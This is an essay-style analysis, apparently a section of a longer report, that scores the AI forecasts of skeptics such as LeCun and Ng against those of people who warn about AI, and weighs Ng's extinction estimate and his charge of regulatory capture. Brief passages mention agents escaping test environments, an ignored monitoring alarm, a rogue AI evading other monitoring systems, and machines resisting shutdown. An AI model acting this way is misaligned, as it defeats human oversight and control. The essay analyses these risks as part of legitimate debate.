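After o3's results in December 2024, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated." He now thought a model could combine its stored programs into a new one by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He did not think o3 was general AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also insisted that its success had required a new idea rather than a larger GPT-4. In 2025, he cut his estimate of the time until general AI from about ten years to about five.

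Chollet had listed two limitations of o3 in the same announcement. It reasoned in ordinary language, so it could not test its reasoning by running it as a program, and he believed it depended on examples of reasoning labeled by human experts. Neither proved to be a limit on this kind of system. A month later, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without such examples. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They scored 99 percent on the public games without retraining the models.

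This method is close to the combination of neural networks and program search that Chollet had long recommended. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that the future belongs to systems that adapt to new problems as a programmer would. He was therefore right that the language models of 2023 needed something more, but developers quickly added it to language models instead of replacing them.

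Chollet remained critical of the newer models. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's technical report, concluded in January 2026 that frontier models' reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage." A model trained on enough similar puzzles may know the elements of a hidden puzzle without having seen it. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 later that year weakened this objection because the games were built to be unfamiliar, though developers could by then practice on the public ones.

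### What a high score leaves open

Chollet's criticism of the fear of superintelligence is mainly about speed. In 2018, he wrote that the danger that worried him was mass manipulation through social media. Mind Matters, a technology news site, highlighted his point that such manipulation does not require especially advanced AI. The manipulation is a serious harm, but it is not an existential risk unless it becomes permanent.

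Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion does not depend on his doubts about language models. He made it in a 2017 essay, when AI's best-known successes were in Go and image recognition, and it would apply to any AI design. High ARC scores therefore do not refute it, and he could expect general AI by 2030 without contradicting it.

Other evidence bears more directly on Chollet's bottleneck argument. He wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing much faster than it had in 1920. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's own team, announcing the 2026 results, pointed to OpenAI's proof concerning the equations of fluid flow and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Mathematics is now advancing faster, but it needs no laboratories, so friction should be lowest there. METR's estimate that AI has helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic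 doesn't settle the argument either. In the formula above, a doubling could mean that all the work now goes twice as fast, or that half of it has become almost instantaneous and the other half is the bottleneck Chollet predicted.

The scores refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot handle a problem they have not seen before, but it is less clear how far the result extends beyond puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. In 2026, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 35.69 percent of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which supports the warning because nobody would call that network generally intelligent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) found that methods that worked on one version of the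 test often did poorly on the next, and that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

In 2024, Chollet proposed that a sign of general AI would be that people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. He never treated a high score as proof of general AI. ARC Prize could still invent such tasks in March 2026. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require genuinely new ideas, which most people do not come up with easily. If its tasks turn out to be hard for ordinary people too, that would suggest that tasks easy for people but hard for AI are becoming scarce.

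All this strengthens the capability premise of Carlsmith's argument, because a system trying to gain power would constantly face situations its training did not cover. It has almost no bearing on the other premises. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns, regardless of its goals. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover what the designers count as winning, and the best models are now very good at that. But this doesn't show that they would keep doing what people want when something else would score higher, because in every game in the test, doing what the designers want is also how a player scores well.

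## How the skeptics' dated predictions turned out

Chollet tied his doubts to a test, so anyone could see when a system passed it. Most skeptics have expressed theirs in talks and interviews, and critics circulate the worst of these remarks as proof that the skeptics do not understand AI. LeCun, in turn, said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake people too soon. Each side can quote embarrassing remarks from the other, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rules to both.

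### Rules for keeping score

A prediction should be judged only if the speaker's own words are on record, outsiders can check the outcome, and the deadline has passed. A claim that something will *never* happen needs no deadline, because one counterexample refutes it. Claims that something will happen eventually should be left out, because they can be confirmed but never refuted, and counting them would favor whoever made the most of them. Each prediction keeps its original deadline, even if the speaker later announces a new one.

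Loose rules for scoring predictions can produce almost any score. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86 percent of his predictions came true, but Luu reports in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that a check of the same predictions put the figure at 7 percent. Luu also judges a forecaster's reasoning separately from the results, since a person can be right by luck or wrong despite sensible reasoning.

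Even strict rules do not help if people only remember the failures. Suppose a researcher makes 20 predictions and gets 6 wrong, and people repeat each failure ten times as often as each success. Someone who knows only the retellings will hear of 60 failures for every 14 successes and think the researcher is wrong 81 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is an extreme case, because it lists 29 people with one failed prediction each and leaves out successes by design. Such a list is useful for finding statements to check, but it cannot show how often anyone is wrong.

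The 15 predictions below are not a random sample either, so the verdicts can't be used to estimate how often each side is right. The first nine predictions come from skeptics and the last six from people who warn about AI.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table under it | GPT-4 answered correctly in 2023, and text-only models did later | Wrong |
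| LeCun | January 2024 | Generative AI would come "soon" to video | OpenAI announced Sora four weeks later | Right |
| Ng | January 2024 | In the short term, a scratchpad would make language models much better at mathematics | OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 | Right |
| Chollet | December 2024 | o3 would score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 | The public version of o3 scored about 3 percent | Right |
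| LeCun | January 2025 | Bracelets that read muscle signals were "happening this year" | Meta began selling one in September 2025 | Right |
| LeCun | January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | No AI matches people across all domains, including physical work | Open until January 2027 |
| LeCun | January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible would make a language model the center of an AI system | Language models are still at the center of the leading systems | Open until January 2030 |
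| LeCun | July 2025 | Human-level AI is at least five years away | Not yet | Open until July 2030 |
| Ng | July 2023 | General AI is decades away, perhaps 30 to 50 years | Not yet | Open until at least 2053 |
| Hinton | November 2016 | Deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years | Hospitals were still hiring more radiologists in 2025 | Wrong |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | In 2022, developers would turn large models into chatbots that were fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Right |
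| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2021–2022 | An 8 percent chance (Christiano) or at least 16 percent (Yudkowsky) that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025 | Both too low |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Some teams at Anthropic got there, by his account, but the software industry did not | Wrong |
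| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Coding agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best published scores that summer were between about 75 and 80 percent | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI would surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 | Not yet due | Open until March 2027 |

### What LeCun said before Sora

The best-known story about LeCun's forecasting concerns OpenAI's Sora, which makes video from written instructions. In the usual version, he told an audience in Dubai that nobody knew how to make AI generate video, and OpenAI embarrassed him a few days later. He did speak in Dubai that week, and Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon* (2024) reported him saying that AI was less sophisticated than cats and dogs. OpenAI announced Sora on February 15, two days after that report. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New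 Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* reported that it could produce up to a minute of "startlingly realistic video."

But LeCun had expected something like this. In an interview at Davos in January, published by the World Economic Forum (2024), he said that generative AI worked for text and images "and soon for video as well as music." His doubts were about using video to teach systems how the world works. In a panel discussion that month, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *The expanding universe of generative models* (2024), he said he had spent nine years trying to do this by training systems to predict what happens next in a video, and that the approach had failed. That remark can be mistaken for a claim that AI cannot make videos.

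After Sora appeared, LeCun continued to distinguish between generating a plausible video and predicting the world in order to act in it. A program that makes a video of a dropped pen only has to show one plausible fall. A robot trying to catch the pen has to predict how that particular pen will fall, and what will change if it moves its hand. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* quoted LeCun's post that modeling the world for action by generating pixels was "wasteful and doomed to failure."

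Early evidence supported LeCun. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) tested Sora and five other video models and found that their grasp of physics was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. But the models passed some tests, which suggests that a system may be able to learn some physical principles just by watching. LeCun's own method has not clearly done better, since V-JEPA 2 scored close to chance on Meta's test of intuitive physics. The evidence is therefore too mixed for a verdict on the post about pixels, and the popular story about Sora does not meet the rule about original words.

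### Deadlines that have not arrived

LeCun's forecast that people will abandon language models has become more specific. In the January 2024 panel, he said nobody "in their right mind" would use them once researchers had worked out how to build planning systems with world models. This forecast could not be proved wrong, because it set no date for the breakthrough. A year later, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he gave the current approach a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that after five years no sensible person would use a language model as the central component of an AI system.

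Because he used the word "central", his forecast could come true even if language models remain in use. In July 2025, he told the audience at the session covered by Digital Watch that language models would still have a role because they are very good at turning thoughts into language. A future machine that uses a JEPA to plan and a language model to communicate would fit his forecast.

The forecast could also come true under a less reasonable definition of a language model. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs." If adding search or reinforcement learning turns a language model into something else, the industry had begun to abandon language models before he made the forecast. A fair test is whether the main component still produces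 its answer token by token, the feature he has criticized since 2023. As far as developers have disclosed, it does in the leading systems of late 2026. The forecast has three years left, so it has not failed yet, but it looks unlikely to come true.

Digital Watch's summary of the July 2025 session turned a minimum into a range when it described him as optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. In the transcript, he said that five years was "the absolute shortest time" he could imagine for being on a good path to it, and that it could be ten or more and was "probably more." He also said that machines might match people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade."

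Nine months later at Brown, he again said it would take five years, at best, to be on a good path. The July 2025 prediction therefore comes due in July 2030, and the April 2026 one in April 2031. Each has to be judged by its own deadline, because the prediction could never be tested if every restatement reset the date.

The two camps are closer on timing than they sound. In 2023, Bengio expected human-level AI in five to twenty years (2028 to 2043), and much of that range is compatible with what LeCun said in 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and signed the Statement on AI Risk, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

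### Remarks without a deadline

Several of the skeptics' best-known remarks cannot receive a verdict, though they still show how the speaker sees the technology.

- Ng's 2015 comparison of killer robots to overpopulation on Mars placed the danger in the far future without saying how far.
- In January 2024, LeCun said that the language-model approach was "saturating." He said the same of scaling a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He did not say which measure of progress should level off.
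- In Dubai in February 2024, he said that systems trained on public data "can't really invent anything," as quoted by Climateer Investing (2024). This described the models of the time.
- In his Harvard slides a month later, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models were not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators. This too was about existing models.
- In 2025, he told the Big Technology Podcast that the idea of a "country of genius in a data center," a phrase associated with Amodei, was "complete BS."
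- In February 2026, an interviewer asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term. LeCun answered, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).
- In May 2026, he told Axios that AI would not reach human level "for quite a while" and that the idea of it eliminating 20 percent of jobs was "ridiculously stupid."

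Under strict rules, speakers can avoid being marked wrong by not giving dates. If LeCun had predicted in 2024 that language models would still be unable to invent anything or use a calculator in 2026, he would have been wrong on both counts. OpenAI's models have since proved open conjectures, and coding agents constantly use search engines and databases. His undated remarks are weaker evidence than a missed deadline, but they show the same tendency as his prediction about the table to underestimate what developers can build on top of text prediction.

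Ng's comparison with Mars has held up worse than his forecast of 30 to 50 years. It implied that the problem was too remote for anyone to work on usefully. By 2026, companies were trying to stop their agents from escaping test environments, and some had failed. His later view of general AI is easier to defend. On the Davos panel in 2024, he said that digital and biological intelligence have different strengths, so a definition that requires machines to match people at everything makes general AI "really tough to create." By that definition, he may well be right that it is decades away. But Carlsmith's capability premise requires only that machines exceed people at the tasks that bring power, which could happen long before they match a ten-year-old at physical chores such as clearing a table.

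### Slow robots and a cake

LeCun's record is better on the physical world. He has argued for years that when people see a machine do one impressive thing, they wrongly expect general ability to follow. PYMNTS quoted his example of cars that learned to drive themselves through the desert, which led people to expect level 5 cars that could drive anywhere a person can. He said that 13 years later, level 5 cars still did not exist. In February 2026, he told an audience in India that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does (Gairola, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, 2026). That summer, he repeated that there were no level 5 cars or domestic robots (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

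These were mostly observations rather than forecasts. But he attributed them to an ability he expected language models to keep lacking, and they still lacked it after two years of rapid progress. Waymo's driverless taxis do carry passengers in several American cities, but only within areas the company has prepared for.

Ng was less cautious. In May 2018, he published *Self-Driving Cars Are Here*, an essay about Drive.ai, a startup whose board he sat on. The company shut down the following year. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for longer than most researchers, also overestimated self-driving cars. He predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

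LeCun's most important correct prediction had no deadline. In a 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was what he then called unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels. Supervised learning, which uses labels, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. Researchers now call the version he favored self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data. Developers begin training every large language model this way, so he was right about the method years before ChatGPT.

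LeCun was wrong about where self-supervised learning would succeed. He told Manyika that he had not expected its success to be mainly in language, a field that did not particularly interest him, and that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He had concentrated on video because he thought a system that could handle video could handle everything, but video was much harder. Reasoning models showed that he had also underestimated reinforcement learning, which he had compared to the cherry on a cake.

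### The forecasts of people who warn

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiology staff grew by 55 percent over the next nine years. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analyzing images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and software that reads scans faster does little to help with that. Ng made a similar mistake in 2017, when he announced that his group's system could diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists and asked whether they should worry about their jobs.

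In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The harms OpenAI listed did become common with later models, although GPT-2 itself looks harmless today and people often cite it as a failed warning. This report doesn't score the warning as right or wrong, because OpenAI described what might happen and made no prediction with a date. LeCun's remark about inventing things is left unscored for the same reason.

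Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities, which allow a finer score. One common measure, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Christiano's 8 percent chance of an Olympiad gold scores (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85, and Yudkowsky's 16 percent scores about 0.71. Yudkowsky did better, but two of the people who have thought hardest about dangerous AI both underestimated it. One question says little about either man, since things with an 8 percent chance do happen. But it does show that underestimating AI is not peculiar to skeptics.

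*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superintelligence, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and exceeds people at nearly everything within about a year. This was never quite the group's central forecast, since Kokotajlo himself then thought 2028 more likely. In December 2025, after a year in which agents improved more slowly than in the scenario, the group published a new model that predicted coding would be fully automated about three years later than its previous model had. But in the group's November 2026 update, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

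The group deserves credit for publishing and explaining its revisions. But its forecast moved three years later and then most of the way back within 19 months, so it is not very precise. The group also should not be able to choose its best version afterward. If the programmers' milestone arrives in 2027, the original scenario will have been right about the date, and the December 2025 model will have put it too late.

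### From a record to an argument

LeCun's record gives a good reason to discount his forecasts about language models, but less reason to discount what he says about robots. He said in 2022 that no amount of text would teach a model about tables, and in 2024 that language models were saturating, so his prediction that they will be obsolete by 2030 is not a reliable guide. Hinton's record is a similar reason for caution about forecasts of how soon machines will replace a profession. Forecasters can also learn from mistakes, as Chollet did when he halved his estimate of the time to general AI after o3, and that is a better sign than never having been shown wrong.

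A track record matters most when listeners cannot check the argument themselves. They cannot yet check a forecast about 2030, so they have to rely on the forecaster's judgment. But engineers can test LeCun's claim about guardrails by building one and counting how often it fails, as they have with parking trucks. His failed prediction about tables does not make those trucks any less safe, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists has no bearing on whether a machine that needs to stay on would resist being switched off.

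Still, some arguments about design depend on a forecast. LeCun's confidence that AI systems can be fixed step by step assumes that their capabilities will grow slowly enough for the fixes to keep up. His habit of underestimating language models weakens that argument. The claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate does not depend on how fast capabilities grow.

The disagreement about extinction itself is the hardest to score. Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent and Ng's of one in 10 million differ by a factor of more than a million, but the years since 2023 have barely tested them. Suppose the true risk is 15 percent, spread evenly over 30 years. The chance of getting through the first three and a half years is

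0.85^(3.5/30) ≈ 0.98

On Ng's figure, the probability that humanity survives to December 2026 is almost exactly 1. Its survival to that date therefore favors Ng by a ratio of about 1.02 to 1, and by less if the danger comes mainly from machines that don't exist yet.

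## Ng's charge that warnings of extinction serve large companies

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." He said lobbyists then used this fear to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he named nobody, but the executives who had given such warnings included his former student Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

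Ng's charge combines three claims: that the people warning of extinction do not believe what they say, that the rules they want would protect the largest companies from competition, and that their warnings harm the public. Each could be true without the others. For example, whether people are sincere does not determine whether the rule they ask for would entrench a monopoly or is one that everybody needs.

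### How the charge grew

Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory." His departure is a good counterexample to the idea that everyone who warns of extinction is protecting an employer, though at 75 he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. But Ng had accused only companies, so Hinton was answering a broader charge than Ng had made.

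LeCun made a version of the charge that Hinton's example could not refute, because it required only a few calculating executives and the scientists who helped them could be entirely sincere. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code. In a post on October 29, which DailyAI reproduces, LeCun also named the executives he thought were doing this on purpose: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He accused them of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he considered control of AI by a few companies the real disaster.

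Ng spoke at a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote that some of the people who promote fears of extinction are sincere, but that many have incentives to exaggerate. He argued that large companies could use licensing and reporting requirements to "pull up the ladder" behind them, nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms" they had conjured, and individuals could win attention and speaking fees. Including nonprofits and individuals made his charge broader but harder to test, because almost everyone who speaks in public gains something from it, and a researcher can also become well known by saying that the fears are exaggerated.

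In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng added that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and influence over regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin looked into the wave of posts that followed and found that they came from imitation rather than coordination. Some technology workers had turned Coxon's format into a joke, replacing extinction with something absurd.

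Jordan told Cerf that the AI companies' calls for regulation were "theater," a way to look good while they carried on and tried to control how anyone regulated them. He expected citing safety to be especially useful once the companies sold shares to the public, because an executive who has to explain each quarter why the company missed its target could tell shareholders that it was working to save humanity.

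### Where one in 10 million comes from

Ng's Senate statement also contains his estimate of the risk. He described one way in which AI might cause human extinction over the next 100 years, broke it into three steps and guessed the probability of each:

- A leading AI system acquires a goal that involves wiping out humanity, on purpose or by accident: less than 0.1 percent.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 percent.
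- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example by obtaining nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them: less than 1 percent.

The product is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called this a hypothetical calculation to illustrate the method and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, though he believed that the risk was "vanishingly small." People often quote the figure without those qualifications. Ng and Carlsmith both multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, and they disagree because Ng's probabilities are far smaller.

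His reason for the first number was that the AI systems of 2023 already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. This is somewhat reassuring about those systems, but the estimate covers a century. He also assumes that a system that knows what people want will do it, which is one of the points the two camps dispute.

The second number depends on how different the other AI systems are. If ten independent systems are watching and each has a 60 percent chance of missing the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, which is within Ng's limit. But if the ten are copies of one model, or if training them the same way gave them the same blind spot, the chance could stay close to 60 percent. Someone also has to act on the alarm. At OpenAI in June 2026, a monitoring tool raised one, but the staff on call let the test continue.

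Ng's last step requires every human to die, which is indeed hard to bring about. It excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so his figure would not cover all existential risk even if all three numbers were right.

Raising each of the three probabilities tenfold, to 1, 10 and 10 percent, makes extinction a thousand times more likely, or one in 10,000. An omission could add just as much risk. If there is a 1 percent chance that Ng overlooked an important route to extinction, and a 1 percent risk of extinction by that route, it alone adds one in 10,000. He would have to be almost certain that his list was complete to defend a total of one in 10 million. Ng sensibly asked the government to fund teams that would list such scenarios and estimate each step properly.

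Ng also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and then overestimate its likelihood. This is a fair reason to distrust a vivid story about killer machines. But it doesn't establish how much to lower an estimate, and people also tend to ignore disasters they have never experienced.

### Whether the people who warn mean it

Skeptics direct this accusation at Amodei more often than at anyone else, but he has worried about the dangers of AI for a long time. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. He joined Ng's laboratory at the Chinese company Baidu the following year. In 2017, while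 working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the companies building advanced AI could be made to cooperate on safety. His fears may be convenient for him now, but he had them before he co-founded Anthropic, so he cannot have invented them to raise its value.

Coxon's resignation tests Jordan's claim that young people who resign over safety only appear to give up money, since they already have their stock options. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he has a stake in the industry. But his post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," which would be unlikely to support the value of that equity.

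*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of a race, though he did not call it fake. In that race, each company believes that if it stops, a rival will go faster. Hubinger backed him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but he was telling future shareholders that the company had no solution to what it calls its most serious problem.

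LeCun no longer seems to think that the warnings are a clever business strategy. In May 2026 he told Axios that people should not listen to AI executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. By October he was telling Forlini that Amodei was deluded, and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." The two accusations are compatible, since people easily believe things that benefit them. But if Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, which is different from the deliberate capture LeCun had described in 2023.

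Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In a November 2023 interview, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who collected these statements in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024, argued that the founders of AI companies toned down their warnings as they acquired investors, lawyers and regulators to worry about, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fear were good for business. A reader replied that Altman could instead have used fear to win support for a new laboratory, then dropped it when safety began to get in the way of profit. Lovely accepted that this was possible, though he guessed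 that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. Public statements alone do not show which explanation is right, and Altman's return to warnings in 2026 is consistent with both.

Suppose, though, that every executive is insincere. What should a listener conclude? Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

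If an executive is equally likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger is real, say with a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's odds that the danger is real should not change. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon earns money from operations has a reason to discount the surgeon's advice, but not to conclude that she is healthy, so she should ask a doctor who has nothing to gain.

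Bengio is the closest match to that doctor. He spoke at the same Senate forum as Ng and was a professor with no AI product to sell. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said that he would like to be convinced that the danger was not real. He said he had collected every reassuring argument he could find and explained why each failed to convince him. He now runs a nonprofit that needs donations, so Ng's remark about phantoms could apply to him, but he started it two years after his warnings began. Jordan, who is harsh about almost everyone else, told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because he does practical work on safety.

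Many other researchers share the worry to some degree. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher. People who think about the subject may have been more likely to respond, and Ng is right that averaging opinions is a poor way to measure a risk. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, is not neutral. But the survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere, because most of those researchers would gain nothing if Altman's company became more valuable.

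One could still object that companies influence what academics believe, since they pay for much of the research. Kevin Wei and his colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and experts in 10 of the 17 interviews named academia as a channel of industry influence. This makes academics' second opinion less independent than it looks. But it doesn't show whether companies push academics toward or away from warnings of extinction, because Meta, some of whose leaders dismissed the danger, also employed and funded many researchers.

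### Who would benefit from the rules

The claim about competition is the most plausible part of Ng's charge. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $5 million a year in tests, reports and lawyers. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 50 percent for one with $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did not improve safety. Economists have studied this kind of regulatory capture since the 1970s, when George Stigler argued that established firms often want strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out.

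Some AI executives did ask for rules of this type. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of ability. But TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on large developers. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous."

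Wei and colleagues found the same thing more generally. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Most of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none at all, rather than strict rules that would shut out competitors. Most also thought that the companies had not yet captured American AI policy. The sample is small and the interviews are almost three years old, but the researchers excluded people who worked for AI developers at the time.

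A company can benefit from both kinds of lobbying. It might support a modest reporting rule that it already satisfies and oppose a rule that could block its next model. In September 2026, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* reported that some experts and former government evaluators thought both companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. This supports Jordan's suspicion that the companies want regulation only if they can control it, but gives less support to Ng's claim that companies use fear to obtain burdensome laws.

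Anthropic fits Ng's picture better than OpenAI does. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei in August, according to Fortune (2026). He argued that Amodei wanted rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Other critics say Amodei has asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected to his plan to start with transparency rules and add binding ones later, because California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a light transparency law. If Amodei expects catastrophe as soon as he says, he should want binding rules now. Asking for less could mean that he is insincere or that he thinks he can't get more, but light disclosure rules are a poor way to keep out competitors.

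Bengio's proposals would restrict the market much more. He told the Senate forum that developers of potentially dangerous systems should have to prove them safe before release, as drug companies do, and that a regulator should decide whether a developer may publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Large companies could afford the proof more easily than small ones. Bengio shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power, and to limit it he proposed several publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories spread across different democracies. Governments might adopt the strict rules but skip the expensive laboratories, which would justify LeCun's warning about ammunition. Even then, the serious side effect of the rules would have no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

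### What the skeptics stand to gain

Ng's test applies equally to the people who dismiss the danger. Wei and colleagues list LeCun among people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. He made his accusation while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models for free. The Decoder compared this strategy to Google's with Android, since Meta could make its models a standard and earn money from the services around them. A rule against releasing such models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI, which kept its models private and sold access to them. The Decoder also pointed out that a scientist as respected as LeCun could choose his employer, and that the open strategy may have been his idea. He may therefore have chosen the job because of his beliefs.

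A company can have as much reason to quiet warnings about AI as to spread them. Lovely cites the journalist Cade Metz, who described a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg brought several of his researchers to help, including LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were going to harm the world.

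Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in startups that use AI, and which republished his Senate statement on its website. He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to work with AI. If lawmakers restricted open models or fear kept students out of the field, he would lose business. He has an interest on the other side too, since he joined Amazon's board in 2024 and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

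LeCun's interests became more complicated when he founded AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion. Fear of AI in general could bring regulation that slows the company. But fear of language models in particular might help it, because the company promises a safer kind of machine. Jordan works at a public research institute in France, so his commercial interest is less obvious than theirs.

Outside research, the people who make the most money from AI generally play down the risk. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, as putting the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Lovely found that the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had also been dismissive or had talked only about the benefits. If talk of extinction were good for the technology industry as a whole, its richest companies would presumably do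 more of it. It could still help a particular laboratory that wants to seem both powerful and responsible. Nobody should reject LeCun's or Ng's arguments because of who pays them, any more than Hubinger's.

### Who gained in 2026

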